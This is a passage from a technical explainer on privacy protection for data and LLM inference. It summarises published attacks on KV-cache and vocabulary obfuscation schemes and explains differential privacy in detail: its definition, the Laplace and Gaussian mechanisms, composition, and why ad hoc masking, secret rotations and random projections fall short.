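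There are 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to shuffle 16 rows. Yi and colleagues showed that an attacker can reduce these to 16 distinguishable results by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token. All the rows of V are then the same, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. In general, the b! shuffles of b rows produce only b distinguishable results.

Subtracting one of these results from another cancels the repeated token and leaves only the effects of S and the marker, which the attacker can then work out. The attacker also knows the repeated token, and KV-Cloak uses a restricted kind of rotation, so the attacker can work out M too. The attacker can then unmask other people's blocks that were protected with the same secrets, and look up each row in a table computed from the public model.

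Yi and colleagues tested their attack on 3,000 real user prompts and eleven models, and recovered every token in the complete blocks they attacked. They did not recover the order of the tokens within a block. They used a language model to guess the order for 602 prompts, and it put 29% of the tokens in the right place and got one whole prompt right. But the tokens can reveal a secret even without their order. In 100 invented requests that each contained a password, card number or other sensitive value, the attack picked the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

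The attacker must be able to read the protected caches and send a prompt through the system while the victim's secrets are in use. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services allow this. When they changed the secrets without repeating the calibration, recovery fell to 0.4%. They found that two other shuffling schemes also reduce to b row arrangements, although recovering text from those would take a different method. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

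### A secret vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AloePri, a system that disguises the data and changes the model to match. The client secretly replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, so "fever" might become "bridge" wherever it appears. The client rearranges the model's weights accordingly before giving the model to the server, so the model processes "bridge" as it would have processed "fever". The model's output uses the same disguised vocabulary, and the client translates it back.

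The server could work out the substitutions by comparing the altered weights with the public originals. To prevent this, the client also adds noise to the weights that represent the vocabulary and multiplies the model's weights by secret matrices that cancel out during the computation. On a model with 671 billion parameters, AloePri reduced accuracy by at most 3.5%, and the attacks that Lin and colleagues tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. On one smaller model, the best attack recovered 25% of tokens.

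Each token always has the same substitute, so the substitutes for common tokens are also common. Lin and colleagues tested attackers who matched tokens by frequency. An attacker who knew the distribution of the client's data had the right token among the top 100 candidates 16.5% of the time. The fixed substitution also lets someone who learns the original version of one disguised prompt recognise all of its tokens in later ones.

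Lin and colleagues do offer a formal analysis, using a modified version of differential privacy. It limits how much the server's view can change for each swap of two vocabulary tokens, and smaller limits mean stronger protection. Suppose the client also replaces some tokens at random before applying the secret substitution, and that this step alone gives a limit of ε₁. With AloePri added, the limit becomes

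ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂) if ε₁ ≤ 2(n − 1)ε₂, and (n − 1)ε₂ otherwise,

where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ depends on the model's weights and the noise added to them.

This limit is always lower than ε₁, as Lin and colleagues say, but the difference is tiny in practice. If the noise is no larger than the spread of the weights, as in their recommended settings, ε₂ is at least about 20n. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, (n − 1)ε₂ is then more than 100 billion. If ε₁ is 1, AloePri's limit is at most a few trillionths lower. Without the random replacements, the limit is over 100 billion, which is no protection. Any further protection depends on how well the scheme resists actual attacks, and Lin and colleagues say it is meant for constrained attackers rather than the worst case.

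### Why counting keys is not enough

A large number of possible keys only stops an attacker who tries them one at a time. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, more than 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers by counting how often each letter appears. Similarly, InstaHide's attackers ignored the signs, so they didn't have to guess which ones the holder had flipped, and KV-Cloak's attackers chose an input on which most shuffles had no effect.

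Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) give a related result in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* for defences that alter a model's internal states without using a secret key. If the alteration is deterministic and never maps two different states to the same one, it removes no information about the prompt. They trained one such defence against an attacker until that attacker recovered only about 50% of tokens. A new attacker, trained on the finished defence, recovered more than 85%. Training had fitted the defence to the first attacker, so testing it against that attacker overstated its safety.

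Encryption starts from a definition of what an attacker must be unable to do. In the standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it is. The attacker can also ask for encryptions of other messages. A cipher passes if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. For widely used ciphers such as AES, the claim that they pass rests on an assumption that they are hard to break, but the definition covers any message an attacker might choose, including one that repeats a single word.

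An encoded training set, like Diffix's answers, also has to remain useful to outsiders, which encrypted data does not. Yi and colleagues' proposed replacement for KV-Cloak encrypts the stored cache and decrypts it in a trusted part of the system before the model uses it. Protecting a cache this way took 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on its length, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. But this protects data only in storage. Cryptographic methods that compute on data while it stays hidden are far slower. Lin and colleagues cite one that takes about eight minutes to produce a single token with a model of 7 billion parameters.

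Those methods usually need the parties to exchange several messages. Carlini and colleagues explain that sending one encoded dataset cannot give the same protection, because whoever receives it can combine it with their own data, train as many models as they like, and learn something new from each. A secure protocol would reveal only the model the parties agreed to train.

A protocol could keep every X-ray hidden during training and still produce a model that has memorised some of them. The model can then reveal those X-rays, because encrypting the training process does not limit what can be learned from the finished model.

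## What differential privacy requires

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result, such as a count, a table or a trained model. It is a condition on the procedure that produced the result, so nobody can check it by inspecting the output. Nissim and colleagues imagine a school employee who publishes 3.5 as a representative grade average for the ninth grade. If she took it from the alphabetically first student, this harmless-looking number reveals that student's exact average.

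### The definition

A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

| Symbol | Read aloud | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P[…] | "the probability that" | The chance comes only from the procedure's own random draws, because the data are fixed |
| M(D) | "M of D" | The output of the procedure when the holder runs it on dataset D |
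| D′ | "D prime" | A dataset that differs from D in one person's record |
| ∈ S | "is in S" | The output is one of the outcomes in S, such as "any count above 60" |
| ≤ | "is at most" | The left side cannot be larger than the right |
| e^ε | "e to the epsilon" | The factor by which the two probabilities may differ, where e is about 2.718 |
| + δ | "plus delta" | A small extra probability by which the limit may be exceeded |

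Let D be the table of six incomes and D′ the same table without Farid. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no output can be more than 1.105 times as likely with Farid in the table as without him. If ε is 1 instead, the factor is 2.72. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, and for every other pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones with people far richer than Farid.

Steinke (2026), in *One-Sided Differential Privacy*, lists the common meanings of "differ in one person's record": replacing a person's data, adding or removing a person, or any of these changes. Dwork and colleagues show that a procedure with a limit of ε for adding or removing a person has a limit of at most 2ε for replacing one, because replacing Farid with someone else amounts to removing one person and adding another. Two data holders who quote the same ε may therefore be promising different privacy guarantees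 if they use different meanings.

Exact answers do not satisfy the definition. The average income is 100 with Farid in the data and 52 without him, so the probability of outputting 100 is 1 with him and 0 without him. The definition limits the first probability to a fixed multiple of the second, which here would be 0.

Publishing a random tenth of the records unaltered also fails. Outputs that contain Farid's record are possible if he is in the data and impossible if he isn't, so with δ = 0 no ε is large enough. Dwork and colleagues use a similar scheme to explain why the definition limits the ratio of an output's probabilities with and without a person, rather than the difference between them. The difference here is at most 10 percentage points, and only 0.1 points if the holder publishes one record in a thousand, yet the sample completely exposes everyone in it. Steinke shows that such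 schemes would pass if the inequality limited only how much more likely an output could become when a person is removed. An output without Farid's record is at most 1/0.9 times as likely when he is absent, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.105.

### Randomised response

Randomised response, a survey method Warner proposed in 1965, is differentially private, although it predates the definition by four decades. Each person randomises their own answer to a sensitive question. Suppose the company with 400 employees asks each of them whether they have diabetes. Hugo flips a coin where nobody can see it. If it lands heads, he answers truthfully. If it lands tails, he flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. He therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

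Hugo says yes with probability 3/4 if he has diabetes and 1/4 if he doesn't. For either answer, yes or no, the larger probability is three times the smaller. The procedure is therefore differentially private with e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that Hugo has diabetes, and then sees him answer yes. Out of 10,000 people like Hugo, 100 would have diabetes, and 75 of them would say yes. Of the 9,900 without it, 2,475 would also say yes. Only 75 of the 2,550 yes answers come from people with diabetes, so the colleague's suspicion should rise from 1% to 2.9%. In general, a suspicion p about Hugo can rise after his answer to at most

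e^ε p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p).

With ε = ln 3, a suspicion of 50% can rise to 75%.

The company can still estimate how many employees have diabetes. If 60 of the 400 do, it should expect 45 yes answers from them and 85 from the other 340, or 130 in total. Doubling the number of yes answers and subtracting 200 gives an estimate that is right on average. The estimate's standard deviation is about 17, which is large for a true count of 60.

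### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

Randomised response belongs to the local model, in which each person's record is randomised before anyone collects it. In the central model, a trusted holder collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the result. The noise then has to hide only one person's effect on that result.

The sensitivity of a statistic f is the most that one person's record can change it:

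Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Hugo can change the number of employees with diabetes by at most 1, so that count has a sensitivity of 1. For a statistic made up of several numbers, the holder adds up the changes in all of them. A table that counts employees by age band also has a sensitivity of 1, however many bands it has, because adding or removing a person changes only one of the counts.

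The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is (1/2b) e^(−|y|/b), where the scale b sets the width, and its standard deviation is √2 × b. The holder sets b = Δ/ε and publishes f(D) plus one draw of this noise.

The proof compares how likely an output t is under two neighbouring datasets. Dividing the two densities gives

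e^(−|t − f(D)|/b) / e^(−|t − f(D′)|/b) = e^((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)/b) ≤ e^(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b) ≤ e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from t to two points can't differ by more than the distance between those points. The second follows from the definition of sensitivity. Since the bound holds at every output t, it also holds for any set S of outputs, with δ = 0.

At ε = ln 3, the company's noisy count of employees with diabetes would have a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 17 for randomised response at the same ε. The gap widens as the number of people grows, because randomised response adds a separate error for each person. In a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) give the example of Apple, which uses the local model to estimate how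 popular different emojis are and gets useful results only for the most popular ones.

### Why the spread of the data doesn't set the noise

People who add noise to records often choose its strength by comparing it with the spread of the data, but this method can't guarantee privacy. The six incomes have a standard deviation of 108, which falls to 13 without Farid's. If the holder gave the noise the same spread as the incomes, the published total would be about 600, give or take 108, with Farid and about 260, give or take 13, without him. Anyone who saw the total could tell whether his income was included.

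The noise has to cover the largest effect any possible person could have, whether or not such a person is in the data. Incomes have no upper limit, so the sensitivity of their total has none either, and no finite amount of noise would be enough. The holder solves this by clipping incomes, for example by deciding in advance to count every income above 150 as 150, which gives the total a sensitivity of 150.

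At ε = 1, the noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 212. The result is nearly useless for six people whose clipped incomes add up to 410. But the noise doesn't grow with the number of people. In a table of 6,000 people, if the number of people is public, the same noise changes the average by about 0.035, or $35 a year.

Clipping also distorts the result. Counting Farid's 340 as 150 lowers the average of the six from 100 to 68. A higher limit would reduce this distortion but require more noise. Near and Darais recommend setting the limits as tightly as possible while leaving only extreme outliers outside them. They also note that differentially private analyses rarely include the highest or lowest value in a dataset, because each is a single person's value.

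### Gaussian noise and the meaning of δ

The Gaussian mechanism adds bell-shaped noise instead. It measures sensitivity as a straight-line distance: square the change in each published number, add up the squares and take the square root. If Δ₂ is the largest such distance, and ε is below 1, noise with variance

σ² = 2Δ₂² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

makes the result (ε, δ)-differentially private.

For a single count, the Gaussian mechanism adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 9.7, compared with 2.8 for Laplace. But if the holder publishes 1,000 counts and one person could change each of them by 1, the sensitivity for the Laplace mechanism is 1,000, while Δ₂ is only √1,000, or about 32. The standard deviation of the noise in each count is then about 306 for Gaussian noise and 2,828 for Laplace.

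The Gaussian mechanism needs a δ above zero because the ratio of two shifted bell curves keeps growing further out in the tails and eventually exceeds e^ε. The δ covers the rare outputs where this happens. Because the ratio grows gradually, these outputs give somewhat more evidence about a person than ε allows but don't expose the whole record.

Other procedures can do far more harm within their δ. Desfontaines's *Almost differential privacy* describes one that publishes the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ, which satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. Publishing the random tenth of records also satisfies it if the holder sets δ at 0.1. Holders therefore usually choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. With δ equal to that fraction, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's record every time and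 still satisfy the definition.

Some variants of the definition limit the tails without allowing such total failures, and Near and Darais recommend them over designing procedures directly with (ε, δ). People often convert the results back to an ε and a δ for comparison, but choosing a larger δ gives a smaller ε, which can make the same guarantee look stronger. For example, one guarantee under a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. Near and Darais suggest using a δ of 10⁻⁵ in most cases and reporting the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

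### Properties that ad hoc masking lacks

Neighbouring datasets share every record except one, so the limit holds even against someone who knows all the others. Suppose an attacker knows which of Hugo's 399 colleagues have diabetes. An exact count of the people with diabetes would then reveal whether Hugo has it. If the count has Laplace noise added at ε = 0.1, an attacker who was 50% sure that Hugo has diabetes can become at most 52.5% sure. By contrast, an attacker who knows a few records can undo a secret rotation of the data.

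The same reasoning applies to attacks that match a release to outside data, as Sweeney did with the voter roll. Near and Darais point out that nobody can re-identify a person whose data are not in the dataset. If ε and δ are small, the attack is therefore nearly as unlikely to succeed when that person's data are included.

Processing the output afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee. Suppose an attacker runs a noisy count through a program. The counts that lead to a particular result form a set S, and the definition already limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any such set. This property, called post-processing, covers spectral filtering, Bayesian estimates, linear programming and any method invented later. An attacker may well remove some of the noise and get a better estimate of the statistic, but the evidence about any one person stays within the same limit.

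Data holders can also post-process noisy results without spending more of the privacy budget, for example by rounding a count or adjusting a set of counts so that they add up to the total. They must work only from the noisy results, since using the original records again would be a new release. Some adjustments make the results less accurate. Near and Darais warn that replacing negative counts with zero pushes the results upwards on average.

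The composition rule limits how much repeated releases can reveal about one person. If the noise in two answers is independent, the probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record can change these by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The ε values therefore add up, and 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 10. The rule still holds if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also covers releases by separate organisations, such as two hospitals that publish differentially private statistics about some of the same patients.

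Averaging repeated answers can still remove the noise, so the holder has to stop answering once the total privacy loss reaches the budget it has chosen. A total of 10 would already give very weak protection, since it would allow a suspicion of 1% to rise to over 99%. But the holder doesn't have to recognise when two differently worded questions ask for the same count, as systems with fixed noise struggled to do, because both answers add to the total.

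Adding up the privacy loss of each answer overstates the total when there are many answers. The Gaussian mechanism treats 1,000 counts as one release with a sensitivity of √1,000, so for a given ε and δ, the noise in each count grows with the square root of the number of counts. This is the same rate as in Asghar and Kaafar's result.

Group privacy extends the limit to several people. Changing the records of k people takes k steps, each from one dataset to a neighbouring one. With δ = 0, each step can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so the limit for the group is kε. At ε = 0.1, a family of five has a combined limit of 0.5, so their presence can make an output at most 1.65 times as likely. The same calculation, which is not available for ad hoc noise, also limits what an attacker can learn when several records are copies of each other or depend on one another.

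The holder has to keep only the data and the random numbers it drew secret. The privacy proof already assumes attackers know how the software works, so the guarantee still holds if they rebuild it, as Gadotti and colleagues did with Diffix. Analysts who know ε can also calculate the likely error. With Laplace noise on a count, the error is below 3/ε about 95% of the time, so at ε = 0.5 the published count is usually within 6 of the true one.

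### What the guarantee does not promise

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning facts about a population and applying them to an individual. Nissim and colleagues give the example of Gertrude, a 65-year-old coffee drinker with a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer puts her chance of dying in the next year at 1% and charges her $1,000. A medical study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000. Her premium rises even if she stays out of the study.

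If she takes part, the researchers may discover that her chance of dying is 50%. Publishing her results could raise her premium to more than $50,000. But if they publish only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can be at most 2.02%, and the premium at most $2,020. The guarantee limits the cost of taking part to $20. It does not prevent the extra $1,000, which comes from other people's data.

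An attacker's beliefs can therefore change by much more than a factor of e^ε after a release. The limit applies to how much including one person's record can change what the attacker would believe after the release. In the randomised response example, it also applied to how much the colleague's beliefs changed on seeing the answer, because Hugo's answer was the only one the colleague saw.

Protection for groups also has to weaken as they grow. If all 400 employees together had the same tight limit as each one separately, the tool would have to give almost the same answers whatever the data contained, and nobody could learn anything from them. Dwork and colleagues similarly note that no statistic can be useful when the ε for each individual is far below one divided by the number of people.

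Differential privacy protects individuals, so a fact shared by a whole department or village may remain visible. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist who worked on the guidelines, told NIST that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. Each member of a small group has the same guarantee as everyone else, because a count has a sensitivity of 1 whether it covers 20 people or 20 million. Extra noise would mainly help hide what the members have in common.

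### Conditions for the guarantee to hold in practice

A proof covers a mathematical procedure, but a data holder runs software on real records. Near and Darais's draft of NIST's guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on those below it. The privacy budget is at the top, and the lower layers include correct software, security, and whom people have to trust. NIST published the final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, after revisions that it said made the draft's language more precise.

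The guarantee depends on the unit of protection as well as the budget. The unit defines what may differ between neighbouring datasets. The electricity company holds 25 monthly readings for each household. If it treats each reading as a separate record and sets ε at 0.1, it protects any one month's reading at that level. Under the rule for groups, a household's whole pattern of use is protected only at ε = 2.5, so it can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 12. Near and Darais give similar examples. Protecting single taxi trips doesn't hide where someone regularly goes, and protecting single visits to a web page doesn't hide repeat visits.

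Protecting all of a person's data has been called the safest default. When people can contribute any number of records, the data holder can keep at most k from each person, which multiplies the sensitivity of a count by k. Limits that reset every month are weaker because they don't protect an activity that recurs each month.

The holder must also choose its clipping limits without looking at the data. If it used the highest income in the table, the limit would jump from 74 to 340 when Farid joined, and the amount of noise would reveal that he was in the table. The holder can safely base the limits on past surveys of other people or general knowledge about incomes.

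Categories can reveal people in the same way. Desfontaines describes a survey in which people give their favourite colour and one person answers "ultramarine". A table with a row for ultramarine shows that this person took part, however much noise is added to the count. The data holder can avoid this by listing the categories in advance and publishing a noisy count for each, including those nobody chose.

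If a data publisher can't list the possible categories in advance, it can publish only those whose noisy counts reach a threshold. With Laplace noise at ε = ln 3 and a threshold of 5, a category containing one person is still published about 0.6% of the time. That failure rate becomes part of δ, and it is too high for most datasets. A threshold of 15 reduces it to about one in ten million but omits more of the rare answers.

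Software can break the privacy guarantee even when the formula is right, because computers store most numbers with limited precision, which leaves gaps between the values they can represent. Near 10 quadrillion, standard 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding noise much smaller than that can leave a value unchanged. Researchers have known about the privacy risks of such rounding for more than a decade, and the main libraries include corrections.

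An analyst who can write queries may also learn about someone from how a query runs. A query could be written to run slowly, or to fail with a divide-by-zero error, only if Joe is in the data. Adding noise to the answer hides neither the delay nor the error. Near and Darais therefore recommend well-tested libraries over custom code, and careful checks on any system that lets outsiders write their own queries.

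Someone also has to keep track of the budget across every use of the data. This is easiest when the holder chooses all the statistics beforehand, publishes them together and then deletes or locks away the records. A holder who takes new questions has to predict how many will come, and refuse any that arrive after the budget is used up. The budget doesn't cover exact statistics from the same data. If the company published the exact number of employees with diabetes alongside its differentially private results, the attacker who knew about Hugo's 399 colleagues could still work out his status.

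The central model doesn't protect people from the data holder or from anyone who steals the original data. Near and Darais suggest that cryptography could remove this weakness while keeping about the same accuracy. It would let a group of organisations compute a differentially private result without any of them seeing all the records. Such methods are often still too slow for large datasets.

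## Common masking schemes measured against the definition

Anyone can work out ε and δ for a masking scheme, even one designed without differential privacy in mind. The calculation compares how likely each output is under two neighbouring datasets. When a data holder adds separate noise to every record, only the masked version of the record that differs helps distinguish the two datasets. The guarantee has to hold for the most easily distinguished pair of records, and common schemes protect that pair poorly.

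### Uniform noise

Suppose a clinic records 1 for each patient who has a disease and 0 for each who doesn't, then adds uniform noise between −1 and 1. A 0 becomes a number between −1 and 1, and a 1 becomes a number between 0 and 2. Half the time, a 0 produces a negative number, which a 1 can never produce. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so no finite ε is enough on its own. The δ has to cover all the negative outputs, which makes it 1/2 however large ε is. A masked value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to come from either original, so it reveals nothing about the patient's status. But half the time the masked value falls outside that range and reveals the status with certainty.

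A wider noise range makes certainty less likely but still possible. For two values a distance d apart and noise between −α and α, δ is d/(2α), up to a maximum of 1. The clinic would need noise between −50,000 and 50,000 to reduce δ to 10⁻⁵. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would give it ε = 1 and δ = 0.

The noise in the table of six incomes ran from −20 to 20, so δ is 8/40, or 0.2, for incomes of 42 and 50. For incomes 40 or more apart, δ is 1 because their masked ranges don't overlap. In Asghar and Kaafar's model of TableBuilder with r = 2, the noise takes five equally likely values. One person changes a count by 1, so δ is 1/5 for each count too large to be suppressed.

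### Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise to a value never lets an attacker rule out any true value completely, but it can come close. Suppose an attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1 is masked with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.25. An attacker who wants to know whether the true value is 0 or 1 can guess 1 whenever the masked value is above 0.41. This rule correctly identifies 99% of the ones and mistakes only 5% of the zeros for ones.

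The simple formula for the Gaussian mechanism works only for ε below 1. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, use an exact condition from earlier work by Balle and Wang:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between the two records, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. With Δ = 1, σ = 0.25 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest ε that satisfies it is 24.4. This allows an output to be about 40 billion times as likely under one value as under the other. A typical masked value gives weaker evidence, by a factor of about 3,000, but ε has to cover all except the rarest outputs.

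More attributes make this worse, because each one gives the attacker another noisy value for the same person. Two records at opposite ends of the range on all 35 attributes are √35, or about 5.9, apart. The table applies the exact condition at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Standard deviation of the noise (range of each attribute = 1) | ε with 1 attribute | ε with 35 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.4 | 380 |
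| 1 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 3.73 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 22 | 0.14 | 1.0 |

To release 35 attributes at ε = 1, the holder would have to add noise 22 times as wide as the attributes' range, which would leave almost no usable information in any single record.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) notes that when ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who starts with even odds can tell two neighbouring datasets apart at most 73% of the time. At ε = 24.4, that limit is so close to 100% that it guarantees no meaningful protection.

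An attack can fail even when ε is large. Swanberg and colleagues report that leading reconstruction attacks have failed against privately trained models with ε from 100 to a billion, though they add that a better attack could overturn such findings. With the noise above, however, the simple threshold rule already separates the extremes of a single attribute. People whose values are close together are much harder to tell apart.

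As with the total of the incomes, no amount of noise gives a finite guarantee for an attribute with no upper limit unless the data holder first clips its values.

Noise with the same correlations as the data, which stopped spectral filtering, can fail the definition completely. In the electricity example, all the true readings lie on one line, and the matching noise moves them only along it. If one household's record is changed so that it lies off the line, the noise spreads in a second direction too, and the masked records almost surely leave the line. An attacker can tell the two datasets apart by checking whether every masked record is on the line, so δ is 1.

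### Secret transforms

A secret rotation also gives no formal privacy guarantee, because it preserves the length of each record. A masked record with the same length as Farid's appears with probability 1 if he is in the table and 0 if he isn't, so δ is 1 for every ε.

A similar argument covers any secret function that the holder applies to every record, as long as it gives different records different results. If two people have identical records, their masked records also match, but they stop matching if one of the originals changes. An attacker can therefore distinguish these neighbouring datasets without knowing anything about the function. A secret neural network of any depth that turns each record into a fixed code has this problem.

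Some schemes combine rotation with noise. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, so rotating records and then adding this noise is equivalent to adding the noise first. The rotation then counts as post-processing, and the file keeps the ε that the noise alone provides. An attacker who knows the other records can estimate the rotation from them, so the rotation adds little protection.

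### Turning the same noise into a private method

These schemes lack a limit on how much one person's data can change the output, noise scaled to that limit, and a record of how much privacy earlier releases have used. A data holder who adds all three can often keep the same noise.

Suppose the attribute scaled from 0 to 1 is a test score for 15 people. The holder clips any score outside that range and publishes one noisy average instead of 15 noisy scores. Replacing one person's record can change the average by at most 1/15, so with the same Gaussian noise as before (standard deviation 0.25), ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ falls from 24.4 to just under 1. For 1,500 people, a standard deviation of 0.0025 gives the same guarantee.

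The private average has a stronger guarantee but a larger error, 0.25 compared with about 0.065 for the average of the 15 separately masked scores. But to publish the separate scores at ε = 1, the holder would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 3.73 to each, and their average would then be off by about 0.96.

The holder also has to add more noise to each release if the average will be released repeatedly. Ten private averages of the same scores, each with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.25, have a combined ε of about 3.6. To keep the total near 1, the holder has to raise the standard deviation to about 0.79 for each release. Uniform noise is harder to fix because its δ stays high unless the noise is very large, so it is easier to use Laplace or Gaussian noise instead.

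### Random projection with a proof

A random transform can also be differentially private without added noise. Blocki, Blum and colleagues proved this in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012) for a random projection that combines different people's records. The projection that Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proposed combines the attributes within each person's record instead, so it leaves one masked record per person.

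As an example with a single attribute, suppose the company with 400 employees draws a standard Gaussian number for each of them, keeps the numbers secret, and publishes the sum of the numbers for employees who have diabetes. The sum is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance equal to the number of employees with diabetes. That variance is 60 if Hugo has diabetes and 59 if he doesn't, so the two distributions are nearly the same, and ε is about 0.09 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

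Suppose nobody else in the company has diabetes. The sum is exactly zero if Hugo doesn't have it and some other number if he does, so the published figure reveals whether he has diabetes. Hugo's protection depends on having enough data from his colleagues.

A single sum also gives a poor estimate of the total. The company can improve it by publishing many sums, each with fresh random numbers, and averaging their squares. With 100 sums, the estimate of the true total, 60, is typically off by about 8.5. But each extra sum weakens the privacy guarantee. According to *The Fast Mixing Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026), the bound on privacy loss, measured by a variant called Rényi differential privacy, grows in proportion to the number of sums.

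For a full table A with one row per person, the holder publishes MA, where M is an r × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and n is the number of people. The condition concerns the table's singular values, which measure how much data lies in each principal direction. If the attributes have mean zero, the square of a singular value is the number of people times the variance in that direction. Blocki and colleagues call two tables neighbours if they differ in one row, by a distance of at most 1. They proved that MA is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every singular value is at least

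w = (16/ε) √(r ln(2/δ)) ln(16r/δ).

This condition is hard to meet. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and r = 100, w is about 10,600. If no record is longer than 1, the table needs more than 110 million people per attribute to meet the condition. The electricity file could never meet it, because its readings don't vary in 24 of 25 directions. Every blend of those readings lies on the same line, and one household off the line would move the blends off it too. Blocki and colleagues give a similar example, a network with two groups and no links between them. The projection shows exactly zero links between the groups, and adding one link is certain to change that.

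Blocki and colleagues solve this by altering the table before projecting it. They replace each singular value s with √(s² + w²), so that every direction has enough data, and tell analysts to subtract w² from the variances they calculate. The guarantee then holds for any table. The error doesn't depend on the number of people or attributes, which is the method's main advantage when analysts want the variance in many different directions. For a simple count, they acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise is more accurate.

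*The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (2025) gives a tighter analysis that still requires a lower bound on the table's smallest singular value. It also shows that adding noise before the projection works by raising that value. Privacy also depends on the distribution of M. *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy and Compressed Sensing* (2014) proves that several well-known sparse projections (those where most entries of M are zero) preserve distances but aren't differentially private.

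To release one masked record per person, a data holder can project the attributes and then add Gaussian noise scaled to the sensitivity of the projection. *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012) proves that this is (ε, δ)-differentially private for neighbouring datasets that differ in one yes-or-no attribute of one user. The (ε, δ) guarantee therefore applies to each single answer, and a user's whole record has weaker protection.

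### PAC privacy

Some formal guarantees require less than differential privacy does. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) proposes one that assumes the data come from a known distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The data holder decides what counts as a successful attack, such as guessing someone's income to within 5. The guarantee limits every attacker to a stated probability of success, even one with unlimited computing power who knows the distribution and the method. Here δ is the attacker's minimum chance of failing, so a larger δ means better protection.

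The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much the output M(X) reveals about the data X. If p₀ is the best possible chance of success before the release and p is the chance after it, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X)).

For example, the holder might secretly pick a random half of the records and analyse only those. Before the release, an attacker has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether Farid is in the chosen half. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, calculate that limiting the information the release gives about the choice to 1/4 caps the attacker's chance after the release at 83.8%, and limiting it to 1/1,024 caps it at 52.2%.

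The holder runs the program on many random samples, measures how much the output varies between them, and adds Gaussian noise to match, so stable programs need little noise. This avoids having to work out the sensitivity, which can be infeasible for a complicated program. In one experiment, Xiao and Devadas trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, using a kind of training for which nobody knows a useful sensitivity bound. Adding noise to the network's weights lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

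They also compared the two approaches by averaging about half of a set of 60,000 images. To keep the information revealed about the sample below 1, PAC privacy needed noise with a typical length of 0.28. A proof based on differential privacy, which holds for any images, needed 17.7, or 63 times as much.

This comparison makes PAC privacy look better than it is. An attacker who starts with even odds needs only ln 2, or about 0.69, of information to be certain whether a particular image was in the sample, so a limit of 1 doesn't rule that out. All 60,000 images share the limit, so the average image must reveal very little, but an unusual one could account for most of it. The differentially private noise of 17.7 protects every image at an ε of about 0.015. By the exact Gaussian condition, noise of about 0.38 would be enough to protect each image at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

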